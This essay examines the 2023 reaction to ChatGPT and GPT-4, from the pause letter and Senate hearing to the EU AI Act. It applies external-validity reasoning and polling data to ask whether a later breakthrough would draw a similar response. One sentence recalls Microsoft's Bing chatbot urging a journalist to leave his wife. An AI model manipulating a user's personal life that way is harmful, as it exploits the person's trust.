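# Conditions behind the 2023 reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 that a later AI breakthrough may not share

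## What happened after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released?

OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, a more capable language model (a program that learns to produce text by processing very large amounts of it). By the end of 2023, tens of thousands of people had signed a call to halt the training of the largest AI systems, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, and the European Union had agreed on the substance of an AI law.

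People often predict how the world will react to the next big advance in AI by extrapolating from the reaction in 2023. That is a single case, and it is a good guide only if the circumstances that shaped it still hold, and some of them may not.

Here, the *2023 episode* means the reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, from ChatGPT's launch to the political deal on the EU AI Act in December 2023. A *shock* is any AI event that abruptly draws wide attention. A *breakthrough* is a large, fairly sudden gain in what AI systems can do, whether or not the public can use them. The *response* to a shock includes public opinion, media attention, company conduct and government action, which do not always change together.

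| Date | Event | Head of response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | (shock) | – |
| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | (shock) | – |
| 22 Mar 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | Public opinion (experts) | No |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies in the US Senate | Government action | No |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | Public opinion (experts and executives) | No |
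| 21 Jul 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | Company conduct | No |
| 30 Oct 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Government action | Yes, mainly on federal agencies |
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley summit; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Government action | No |
| 8 Dec 2023 | EU negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act | Government action | Not until it became law in 2024 |

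Expert letters are listed under public opinion because they expressed a view and did not require anyone to act, though they don't fit the category perfectly. Media attention has no row because it built up over months.

### Two shocks, three and a half months apart

OpenAI did not expect much from the launch of ChatGPT. It offered the chatbot as a free "research preview" to collect feedback (OpenAI, 2022). According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million within five days. ChatGPT, the first of the two shocks, was more a product release than a breakthrough, since the underlying model was not new. That model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished its main training in early 2022, most of a year before the release, and OpenAI then tuned it for conversation.

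Attention to AI rose before GPT-4 came out, in Sweden as well as the United States. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and identifies 74 articles about AI. The count began to climb in January 2023. Most of the growth came from pieces about near-term risks, such as biased or unreliable systems, with a smaller rise in pieces about long-term or existential danger. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians wrote 14, and none of the politicians' articles dealt with long-term risk. The sample is small and consists of opinion pieces rather than news reports, but the timing of the increase fits the view that ChatGPT alone was enough to start the public debate.

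GPT-4 was a clearer gain in ability than ChatGPT had been, but its audience was narrower. *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that only paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it in OpenAI's own chatbot, and that it scored higher than its predecessor on tests such as the bar exam.

Part of the reaction to GPT-4 came before its official release and can be mistaken for a late reaction to ChatGPT. On the day of the release, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search engine already ran on GPT-4. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded*, anyone who had tried the Bing preview in the previous six weeks had used the model without knowing it. Murray (2023) recalls the best-known incident of that February, when Microsoft's chatbot urged a technology journalist to leave his wife.

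Every dated response in the table came after GPT-4's release on 14 March. Experts and governments may have been responding to ChatGPT four months or more after its release because institutions are slow. Or GPT-4 may have mattered in its own right, because it showed how fast the systems were improving. The record does not settle which explanation is right. The pause letter called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which favours the second explanation, but the senators who opened the May hearing talked mostly about ChatGPT and the public's fascination with it, which favours the first. Either way, the reaction followed a free mass-market product and, soon after, a visibly stronger model, so a forecaster who asks only what "a release like ChatGPT" would do today leaves out the second release.

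### Warnings and a hearing

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, and newspapers such as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) were covering it on 29 March. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

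More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom". *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), published by his Future of Life Institute, credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. Hearings, White House meetings and stricter EU drafts did follow, as it notes, but it is much harder to say whether the letter caused any of them, because the officials involved had also been exposed to ChatGPT for months.

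Experts also disagreed with each other. Bruinsma and colleagues note the reply from Timnit Gebru and others at the DAIR Institute, who wanted to focus on concrete, present harms instead of distant catastrophe.

On 16 May a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness, and Blumenthal described the effort as "deeply and broadly bipartisan".

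Altman asked for regulation. He told the senators that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). The law firm Pillsbury records that he discussed an agency that would license AI programs. Congress did not create a federal AI agency, although Pillsbury also records that senators of both parties, including the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrat Cory Booker, supported the idea.

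Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. It also cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but an advocacy group chose that poll, and a single poll cannot show whether opinion had changed. The statement was easier to sign than the pause letter because it made no specific demands of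 the companies whose leaders signed it.

### From promises to law

Government action slowly became firmer in the second half of 2023. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments, including internal and external security testing of their systems before release. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes the commitments as non-binding. The administration presented them as a step toward firmer measures. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that the administration was preparing an executive order and that the president would seek bipartisan legislation.

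The president signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, but it also used an existing defence-production law to make companies report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The order was binding from the start, though no new legislation backed it.

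At a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes. These government bodies would test advanced models and study their dangers, but had no power to block a release.

The EU AI Act is the only item in the table that a legislature turned into general law, and its existence owes the least to ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that two committees of the European Parliament had backed a draft a week before Altman spoke in Washington. Its content did change during the 2023 episode. The Commission's original text had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which, like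 GPT-4, can serve many different uses. Member states had begun to draft some before ChatGPT appeared, but the deal of 8 December went much further. It required documentation from all providers of such models and added testing, incident reporting and security duties for the most powerful models.

American policy work also began before ChatGPT. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, places the July commitments six months after the federal standards institute released a voluntary risk-management framework. The institute had been preparing that framework since before ChatGPT launched. The 2023 response was fast partly because such drafts already existed. Without them, a later breakthrough could cause as much alarm but lead to less legislation.

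The usual list also leaves out two binding measures that came before Biden's order. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks starting at the end of March, and China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August.

The US legislative response consisted mostly of proposals. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law, however. State legislators introduced 191 bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14, mostly on narrow matters such as deepfakes in political advertising or police use of AI.

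### What moved among local officials

Unlike most accounts of the year, the same paper reports answers to identical questions from before and after ChatGPT's release. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys elected officials, drew random samples from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022 (the paper gives April–May in one place and May–June in another), 524 officials answered, and in May and June 2023, 504 did. The samples were separate, so the results show how the group differed between the two years, but not whether any individual changed their mind.

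Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 percent in the first sample to 74 percent in the second, in 2023. In a regression controlling for party, age, education and the character of the district, support was a statistically significant 0.37 points higher in 2023 on a five-point scale. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans (59 percent versus 55), which should, if anything, have lowered support. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved. The narrowing is less certain than the overall rise, because a test of whether the parties had moved by different amounts found no significant effect.

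Officials' expectations of how AI would affect jobs, surveillance, democracy or mental health between 2025 and 2050 did not change significantly, and neither did their views on specific policies such as stronger antitrust rules or a robot tax. ChatGPT may have made officials want regulation in general without changing what they feared or which rules they favoured, but the survey's design made this pattern more likely to appear. Every official answered the general question about regulation, while each saw only five of the fifteen policy items, and the statistical correction for running many tests made small shifts even harder to detect.

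By contrast, the raw share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023. The regression did not include this question, which was also the outcome measure in a separate experiment within the survey, so this result deserves less weight than the finding on regulation.

The survey also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of GPT-4's. The second wave began after both releases and the pause letter, around the time of the Senate hearing, so any shift in the officials' views reflects the whole sequence of events up to early summer. Hatz and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out other influences in the same period. Across both years, just over half of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

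### What lasted

A *policy window* is a limited period in which a policy that was politically out of reach can pass. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window had been too small for safety advocates' ambitions. He expected the executive order to be in danger, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have set safety duties for the largest models, had already failed.

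The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is still in place. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, though Leicht doubted how far they would reach as Europe's influence in AI declined. The safety institutes also remain, under new names that reflect a change of emphasis. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The July commitments were not legally binding, so they could not be repealed.

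Leicht thinks the institutes were the better investment. A new body of experts places little burden on industry and gives opponents little to organise against, whereas regulation of future dangers imposes burdens immediately and shows its benefits late, if at all. He also doubts that the whole effort made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. This is one analyst's judgement, and he concedes that it is less persuasive if AI risk arrives in sudden jumps, without smaller harms as warnings. But the executive order, which had the most immediate force of any measure in Washington, was also the easiest to remove, so even if a later breakthrough produces government action, that action may not last.

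Hatz and colleagues make a prediction of the first kind. Since AI tends to advance in sudden steps, they write, it seems reasonable to expect further substantial jumps in support for regulation. If officials in 2023 were responding to the technology alone, the inference is a fair one. If the response also depended on the circumstances in which the technology arrived, it needs those circumstances to return. Five conditions are the likeliest to have mattered, and whether each of them really held in 2022 and 2023 is itself open to question:

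1. The public had paid AI little attention before ChatGPT.
2. Most people were using a system of this kind for the first time.
3. AI was not yet an issue on which the political parties had taken opposite sides.
4. The AI industry had little organised political opposition to regulation.
5. No earlier AI shock of that size had dulled the response.

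## When can one past case predict the next?

When Hatz and colleagues predict further jumps in support for regulation, they assume that their 2023 result has *external validity*. Findley, Kikuta and Denly's *External Validity* (2021) defines this as the extent to which inferences from a study's sample apply to a broader population or to other target populations. *Generalizability* concerns inferences to the population the sample came from, such as from the officials who answered a survey to all American local officials in 2023. *Transportability* concerns inferences to a different population, such as the officials who will be in office when the next breakthrough arrives.

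Using the 2023 episode to forecast the reaction to a later AI breakthrough assumes that what held in 2023 will hold under different conditions. Findley and colleagues call this transportability and consider it harder to establish than generalizability, which is whether a finding holds for the population the sample came from. It is also impossible to check such a forecast when it is made.

A finding may fail to carry over along six dimensions: mechanisms, settings, treatments (the supposed causes), outcomes, units (the people or bodies studied) and time. These can interact. In one stylised example, a survey experiment on foreign aid and social trust in Liberia might give the same result in a later year, or with a different measure of trust, but not when both change. A later AI breakthrough changes most of the six at once, since a different system reaches a more experienced public in another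 political climate. People often change the outcome too, for instance when they use a 2023 shift in the polls to predict legislation.

### Scope conditions and moderators

A *scope condition* is a circumstance that must hold for a finding from one case to apply to another. Wikitheoria, a website that breaks theories into standard parts, describes it as a statement of the "provisional domain" in which a theory's propositions apply. A *moderator* is a circumstance that strengthens, weakens or reverses the effect of a shock.

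Suppose a trial finds that a sleeping pill works in adults. If nobody knows how children's bodies process the drug, adulthood is a scope condition, and doctors can't use the trial to predict the pill's effect in children. If doctors know that coffee weakens the pill, coffee is a moderator, and they can still use the trial to make a prediction for coffee drinkers. Similarly, if a later breakthrough lacks one of the five conditions, and that condition was a scope condition, we can't use the 2023 response to predict the next one, which could be weaker or stronger. The distinction matters because people tend to treat the loss of any of the five conditions as a reason to expect a weaker response.

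Many causes also work only in combination. Findley and colleagues call such a cause an *INUS condition*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie's term for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A dropped cigarette burns down a house only if something flammable is nearby, and houses also burn down because of bad wiring. ChatGPT's release may have been a cause of this kind. If so, an equally impressive release could cause little reaction without the circumstances that accompanied the first. A strong reaction could also come from a different combination, such as a serious accident in a year when people have no new kind of AI to try.

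### Direction and size

A claim about the direction of an effect carries over more easily than a claim about its size. *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson, 2025) separates the two formally. Here τ(θ) is the effect of a cause in a setting θ, with the comparison and measurement method held fixed. A mechanism has *exact* external validity between two settings if τ(θ₁) = τ(θ₂), and *sign-congruent* external validity if τ(θ₁) and τ(θ₂) have the same sign. Exact external validity implies sign-congruence, which is a much weaker requirement because it allows the effects to differ in size, as they usually do.

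Slough and Tyson mention a drug that helps women and does nothing to men. Its average benefit depends on how many women are in the sample, but is positive as long as there are some. If ChatGPT affected only people who had never used such a system, the size of the public reaction would depend on how many of them there were, but its direction would stay the same until none were left.

Findley and colleagues similarly advise tying inferences to mechanisms rather than to specific estimates. They cite some contrary evidence from Vivalt (2020) that estimates from many randomised trials generalise, but object that her method cannot correct for how researchers chose their sites. Vivalt also had many trials to pool, whereas the 2023 reaction is a single case.

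Even a prediction of the effect's direction could be wrong. Slough and Tyson show that comparing two results is informative about external validity only if the studies are *harmonised*, meaning that they measure the same thing in the same way and compare the same two states of the world. Repeating a survey question word for word keeps the measurement the same, but the comparison is harder to match. In 2023 it was between a public with a capable chatbot and a public without one, whereas for the next breakthrough it will be between a public with very capable systems and a public with better ones. The measured effect could therefore shrink, or even change sign, although the mechanism had stayed the same. Collecting more cases doesn't solve this because, according to Slough and Tyson, additional studies average out random error but magnify the discrepancies that come from mismatched designs.

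A moderator can also reverse an effect. If party leaders take opposite sides on AI, one event could raise support for regulation among one party's voters and lower it among the other's, and the national average would hardly move.

### Why 2023 is weak evidence even about 2023

In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researcher's control divide people more or less at random into affected and unaffected groups, and the unaffected group suggests what would have happened otherwise. The 2023 episode had no unaffected group, because news of ChatGPT reached people who never used it and countries where it was unavailable. Italy's four-week block is about the closest thing to a comparison, but a poor one, because Italians could still read about the chatbot and the block was itself part of the response.

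The remaining method is to compare before and after, which attributes to ChatGPT and GPT-4 the effects of everything else that changed in between. Image generators had opened to the public during 2022. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, with limits on AI among their demands. The EU would have continued work on its AI Act without any chatbot. Some of these events are hard to separate into causes and effects. ChatGPT may have contributed to the writers' concern about AI, so subtracting the strike's influence removes part of the response, while leaving it in counts a labour dispute as a reaction to a product.

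Findley and colleagues put the possible errors into one equation:

*estimate from the sample = effect in the target population + b_S1 + b_S2 + b_P + b_V*

Two of the errors concern the study itself. The treated group may have differed from the untreated group beforehand (b_S1), or may react to the treatment more or less strongly than the untreated group would have (b_S2). The other two arise when someone applies the result elsewhere. The people in the sample may respond differently from the people of interest (b_P). The researcher may also have measured something other than what the question is about (b_V), such as support for regulation when the question is whether a law will pass.

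The equation assumes a treated and an untreated group, so for 2023 it is useful only as a list of possible errors. Findley and colleagues find no reason in principle to think any of the four errors is less harmful than the others. Even a perfect study of what ChatGPT did in 2023 would not change b_P or b_V.

### Two models that fit the same year

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the shock of 2023 had size 20 and the response had size 100, so something multiplied the shock by five. In the first-use model, the multiplier came from people trying such a system for the first time, and without that the response equals the shock. In the lasting-factor model, the multiplier came from something still present, such as general unease about powerful technology.

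| Model (invented numbers) | Response in 2023 to a shock of 20 | Predicted response to an equal shock without first hands-on use |
|---|---|---|
| First-use model | 100 | 20 |
| Lasting-factor model | 100 | 100 |

Both models fit the 2023 totals exactly but their predictions differ by a factor of five, so studying those totals more closely would not help choose between them.

Mixtures of the two fit equally well. Let first use add *a* to the multiplier and the lasting factor add *b*:

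*response = shock × (1 + a + b)*

The 2023 figures give 1 + *a* + *b* = 5, so *a* + *b* = 4, but they don't determine *a* and *b* separately. Without first use, the predicted response to an equal shock is 20 × (1 + *b*), which is 40 if *b* is 1 and 80 if *b* is 3. The prediction lies between 20 and 100 if neither factor dampened the 2023 response. If trying the chatbot reassured people, so that *a* was −1, then *b* must be 5 and the next response would be 120. All these predictions are positive, which illustrates why direction is safer to forecast than size.

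Other events that year add further uncertainty. If they accounted for 30 of the 100, the multiplier was 3.5, and the lasting-factor model predicts 70 instead of 100.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal question *identifiable* under a set of assumptions if all models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same answer. The first-use and lasting-factor models produce the same 2023 data but predict different sizes for the next response, so that size is not identifiable from 2023 alone. Identifying it requires another assumption or more data.

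Their main example is applying the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, we can calculate the average effect in New York by multiplying the effect at each age in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers of that age and adding up the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the treatment helps 10 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old. It would then help 20 percent of people in a city split evenly between young and old, and 25 percent in a city where three quarters are old.

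Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and found that skill levels differ between the cities. Skill doesn't affect the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does. New Yorkers may simply learn earlier and the two populations may be equally old, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. Or the populations may differ in age, and the result may need adjusting. Because nobody measured age, the data look the same either way. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result can be transported depends on why the populations differ, and can't be determined from the statistics alone.

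Forecasters who work from 2023 have less evidence than the researchers in Los Angeles, who at least had young and old patients in the same trial. For the episode as a whole, each of the five conditions either held or did not. Comparing individuals who tried ChatGPT in 2023 with those who didn't is useful, but people chose for themselves whether to try it. Those who didn't also heard about it from colleagues and journalists who had, so the comparison can miss an effect that spread through society.

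The AI shocks since 2023 provide further cases. In the invented example, if a second shock of 20 met no first-time users and drew a response of 40, we could conclude that *b* is 1 and *a* is 3, but only if nothing else had changed. If AI had also become a party issue, the 40 would reflect both that change and the absence of first-time users. Similarly, if all five conditions had lapsed before a later shock, we could estimate only their combined effect.

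A single case can be stronger evidence when its circumstances made the result unlikely. Findley and colleagues note that a finding that holds in a "least likely" case should hold in many others. If most of the five conditions strengthened the response, 2023 was an unusually favourable case, and that year's alarm is weak evidence that a similar shock would cause as much alarm again. By the same reasoning, what failed in 2023 is fairly informative. No laboratory paused and Congress passed no comprehensive law, so a shock of similar size in less favourable circumstances would probably not lead to a pause or such a law, though a much larger shock might. The inference also fails if the conditions held the response back, which has to be checked for each one.

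### Five questions for each condition

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on external validity consists mostly of "threats", explanations of what might go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Threats are safer to cite, they write, because an explicit assumption invites criticism. "2023 was different" is a threat in this sense. It is true of any year and yields no forecast. To get one, a forecaster has to commit to answers that others can dispute, and five questions bring them out:

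1. Did the condition really hold in 2022 and 2023? If it did not, its absence today is no reason to expect a response different from the one in 2023.

2. By what mechanism did it act? Conditions can stand in for one another, as language skill did for age. People who had paid little attention to AI before ChatGPT were probably also people who had never used a chatbot. If the surprise of using one produced the reaction, the greater attention that people pay to AI now matters less than it seems to.

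3. Does it hold now? This is often the easiest question, because it asks for a description and not for a cause. *Knowledge Decays*, a paper on whether findings stay valid over time, points out that quantitative description costs much less to keep up to date than causal knowledge does. A pollster can ask every year how many people use AI, but nobody can rerun 2023 without ChatGPT.

4. Which heads of response does it touch, and in which direction? An organised lobby might stop a bill without changing what newspapers print or what voters think. A forecaster with one main case can often defend an answer such as "less legislation", but seldom a percentage.

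5. Can it return? No one can try a chatbot for the first time twice, though a very different kind of system might give people another first encounter. Lobbying depends on money and on what companies want, and both can change within an election cycle. A condition that has lapsed today may therefore hold again by the time the breakthrough comes, and a forecast for next year can differ from one for 2035 even if the technology is the same.

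## How little attention did AI get in 2022, and how much does it get now?

The first of the five conditions is that the public had paid little attention to AI before ChatGPT. "Attention" here means three things that pollsters measure separately. *Awareness* is how much people have heard about AI. *Concern* is how much they worry about it. *Priority* is how they rank it against other issues when deciding how to vote or what the government should work on. Awareness and priority together make up an issue's *salience*. Concern is an opinion that people can hold without giving AI much thought, so a voter who tells a pollster she is very worried about AI may still vote based on food prices.

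Since 2022 the three have moved by very different amounts, so whether the condition still holds depends on which of them a forecast needs.

### Awareness and news coverage

Nearly all American voters have recently heard something about AI. In June 2026 the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026) asked registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about various topics. For AI, 48 percent answered "a lot", 36 percent some, 10 percent not too much, and 6 percent nothing at all. Fewer answered "a lot" for social media (40 percent) or health care costs (36 percent). The firm did not draw its respondents at random, so these figures are approximate.

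They point to a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when a measure is so close to its maximum that it can't rise much further. The room left depends on which answer we count. The share of people who have heard anything about AI can rise by only 6 points, but the share who have heard a lot could still rise by 52. A later breakthrough can make people talk about AI much more, but unlike ChatGPT, it can't introduce many people to the subject.

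The evidence on awareness in 2022 is less direct. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) uses Google Trends, a record of how often people search for a term, and describes public interest after ChatGPT's launch as several orders of magnitude higher than in the year before. Some of that increase was automatic, because the paper charts searches for "ChatGPT" as well as "AI", and ChatGPT had no searches before it existed. Use of the chatbot is a second rough guide, since anyone who has used ChatGPT has heard of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 18 percent of American adults had used it in 2023 and 44 percent in 2026, though the wording changed in 2026. Awareness was at least that high in each year, and probably much higher.

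News coverage is better documented. Ryazanov and his co-authors collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. After removing duplicates and articles that never mentioned AI in the text, they had 5,846 articles. They report that media attention rose tenfold after the launch. The coverage also relied more on experts and political leaders than before, and it linked AI more closely with danger. Most earlier studies of AI in the news had found a broadly positive tone.

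The same summary describes coverage before the launch as already at "historically high levels". Earlier research had found a steep rise beginning between 2014 and 2016. In June 2022, people also argued publicly over a claim by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. So the condition of low attention held in 2022 only by comparison with 2023, since coverage was already high by the standards of ten years earlier.

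### What would a second rise in coverage look like?

If a later breakthrough is as newsworthy as ChatGPT was, a forecaster has to decide whether to assume that coverage will grow by the same number of articles as in 2023 or by the same multiple. The two assumptions give very different forecasts.

Take an average of 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it. Six months of each make 5,844, almost exactly the total that Ryazanov and colleagues collected. The rise was then 710 articles a month, or a multiplication by about 6.4. If the next shock starts from 842 articles a month, the two methods give these forecasts:

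| How the rise repeats | Calculation | Articles a month | Per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an addition | 842 + 710 | 1,552 | about 3 a day |
| As a multiple | 842 × (842 ÷ 132) | about 5,370 | about 10 a day |

The forecasts differ because the starting point is now more than six times higher. Before ChatGPT, the average site in the sample ran one AI article about every four days, so an editor could multiply coverage by six by moving a reporter or two onto the subject. After the launch, the average site ran about one and a half a day. Another sixfold increase would require ten articles a day, all competing with other news. A site might manage this for a week after a serious accident, but it is hard to imagine one averaging that many over six months.

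The addition is more plausible, although it could also be too high. In 2022 a big AI story mostly took space from other subjects, but now it may take space from other AI stories, such as a product launch or a lawsuit. The total would then rise by less than 710 even if the new event got as much coverage as ChatGPT did.

The precise numbers matter less than the gap between the two forecasts. The six-month averages rose by a factor of 6.4, so the summary's "tenfold" may compare something else. If the averages had risen tenfold, they would have been about 89 and 886, and the forecasts would be about 1,680 and 8,860, which are even further apart. The articles came from Google searches, and Ryazanov and colleagues mention signs that Google favours recent pages. That would exaggerate the rise, though they doubt it seriously damages the dataset. The 842 figure is an average for the first half of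 2023, and if sites publish more about AI today, multiplying is even less plausible.

The increase was not confined to English-language media, since Bruinsma and colleagues found one in Swedish opinion pages too.

### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, has asked adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the exact dates and results. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age. The last four columns give the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

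| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 12–18 Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 12–18 Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 9–15 Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 22–28 Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

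Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. The December survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch and found concern only one point higher than a year earlier. Pew had changed the question's wording (the 2021 version explained what AI programs do), so the one-point difference means little. But there is no sign that the argument over LaMDA, or ChatGPT's first two weeks, had alarmed the public. The jump came sometime in the next seven and a half months, so Pew's figures, like the survey of local officials, don't show how much of it was due to ChatGPT and how much to GPT-4 and the expert warnings.

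Most of the net change came from people with mixed feelings. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were more excited fell by 5.

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), also has a wave from before ChatGPT. The researchers put the same questions to 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and to 1,169 different people in April and May 2023. In the second wave, people attributed more mental faculties to AI, showed more moral concern for its welfare and felt more threatened by it. All three increases were statistically significant. Opposition to building AI systems with minds also grew, and in 2023, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

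The two AIMS waves were almost a year and a half apart, so they can't show whether people changed their views after the LaMDA argument or after ChatGPT. Pew's flat result in December 2022 makes the later date more likely, at least for the feeling of threat. AIMS is more informative about what people thought beforehand. In 2021, 37.2 percent of respondents agreed that sentient robots or AIs should have legal rights, compared with 38 percent in 2023. Many people were therefore willing to give an opinion on AI when asked, even on a question they had probably seldom considered. Because AI got little attention in 2022, they may have held their opinions loosely, which would have made those opinions easier for a shock to change.

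#### Was there one jump and then a plateau?

In the four surveys since August 2023, the national total has stayed between 50 and 52 percent, a range that sampling error alone could produce. This could mean that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed people's minds once and that nothing since has had much effect.

Concern changed more within some age groups than in the total. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64, changes that nearly cancel out in the total. In 2023 the oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest, and by 2026 the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

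Pew's question also measures only the balance between concern and excitement, not the strength of either. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened today would give the same answer both times. The trend was different when Fox News polled registered voters on how worried they were. In the poll behind *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier. Among voters under 30, worry rose 13 points. The poll covered about a thousand voters and had a margin of error of 3 points, so the 7-point rise is probably real, though the true rise could be a good deal smaller.

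Fears about job losses have also grown. McClain and Park report that 71 percent of adults now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent.

The average balance of feeling has plateaued, but that doesn't mean the public has stopped reacting. The plateau suggests how far the next jump could go. In six surveys, no age group has gone above 61 percent on Pew's question, and the two oldest groups have not exceeded their 2023 levels. If roughly 60 percent is a practical limit, a later breakthrough could add only about 8 points to the national total. Repeating the 14-point jump of 2023 would take the total to 66 percent, higher than Pew has recorded for any age group. The limit is a guess from a few surveys, and a frightening enough event could push the total past it, but it is a better starting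 point than assuming another 14-point jump.

These levels are for the United States only. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. Concern may have more room to rise in those countries, but a single comparison can't show whether it also jumped there in 2023.

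### Priority against other issues

On priority, the polls seem to contradict each other. Depending on the poll, AI matters to 1 percent of Americans or to 44 percent.

The lowest figures come from the polling company Gallup, which regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, in August and September 2026, 1 percent gave an answer that Gallup classifies under the advancement of computers and technology. From May to July the share was below half a percent. The category is broader than AI, but it may also miss some people who have AI in mind, since someone who fears losing a job to it may answer "unemployment". In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, and 13 percent named inflation or the cost of living.

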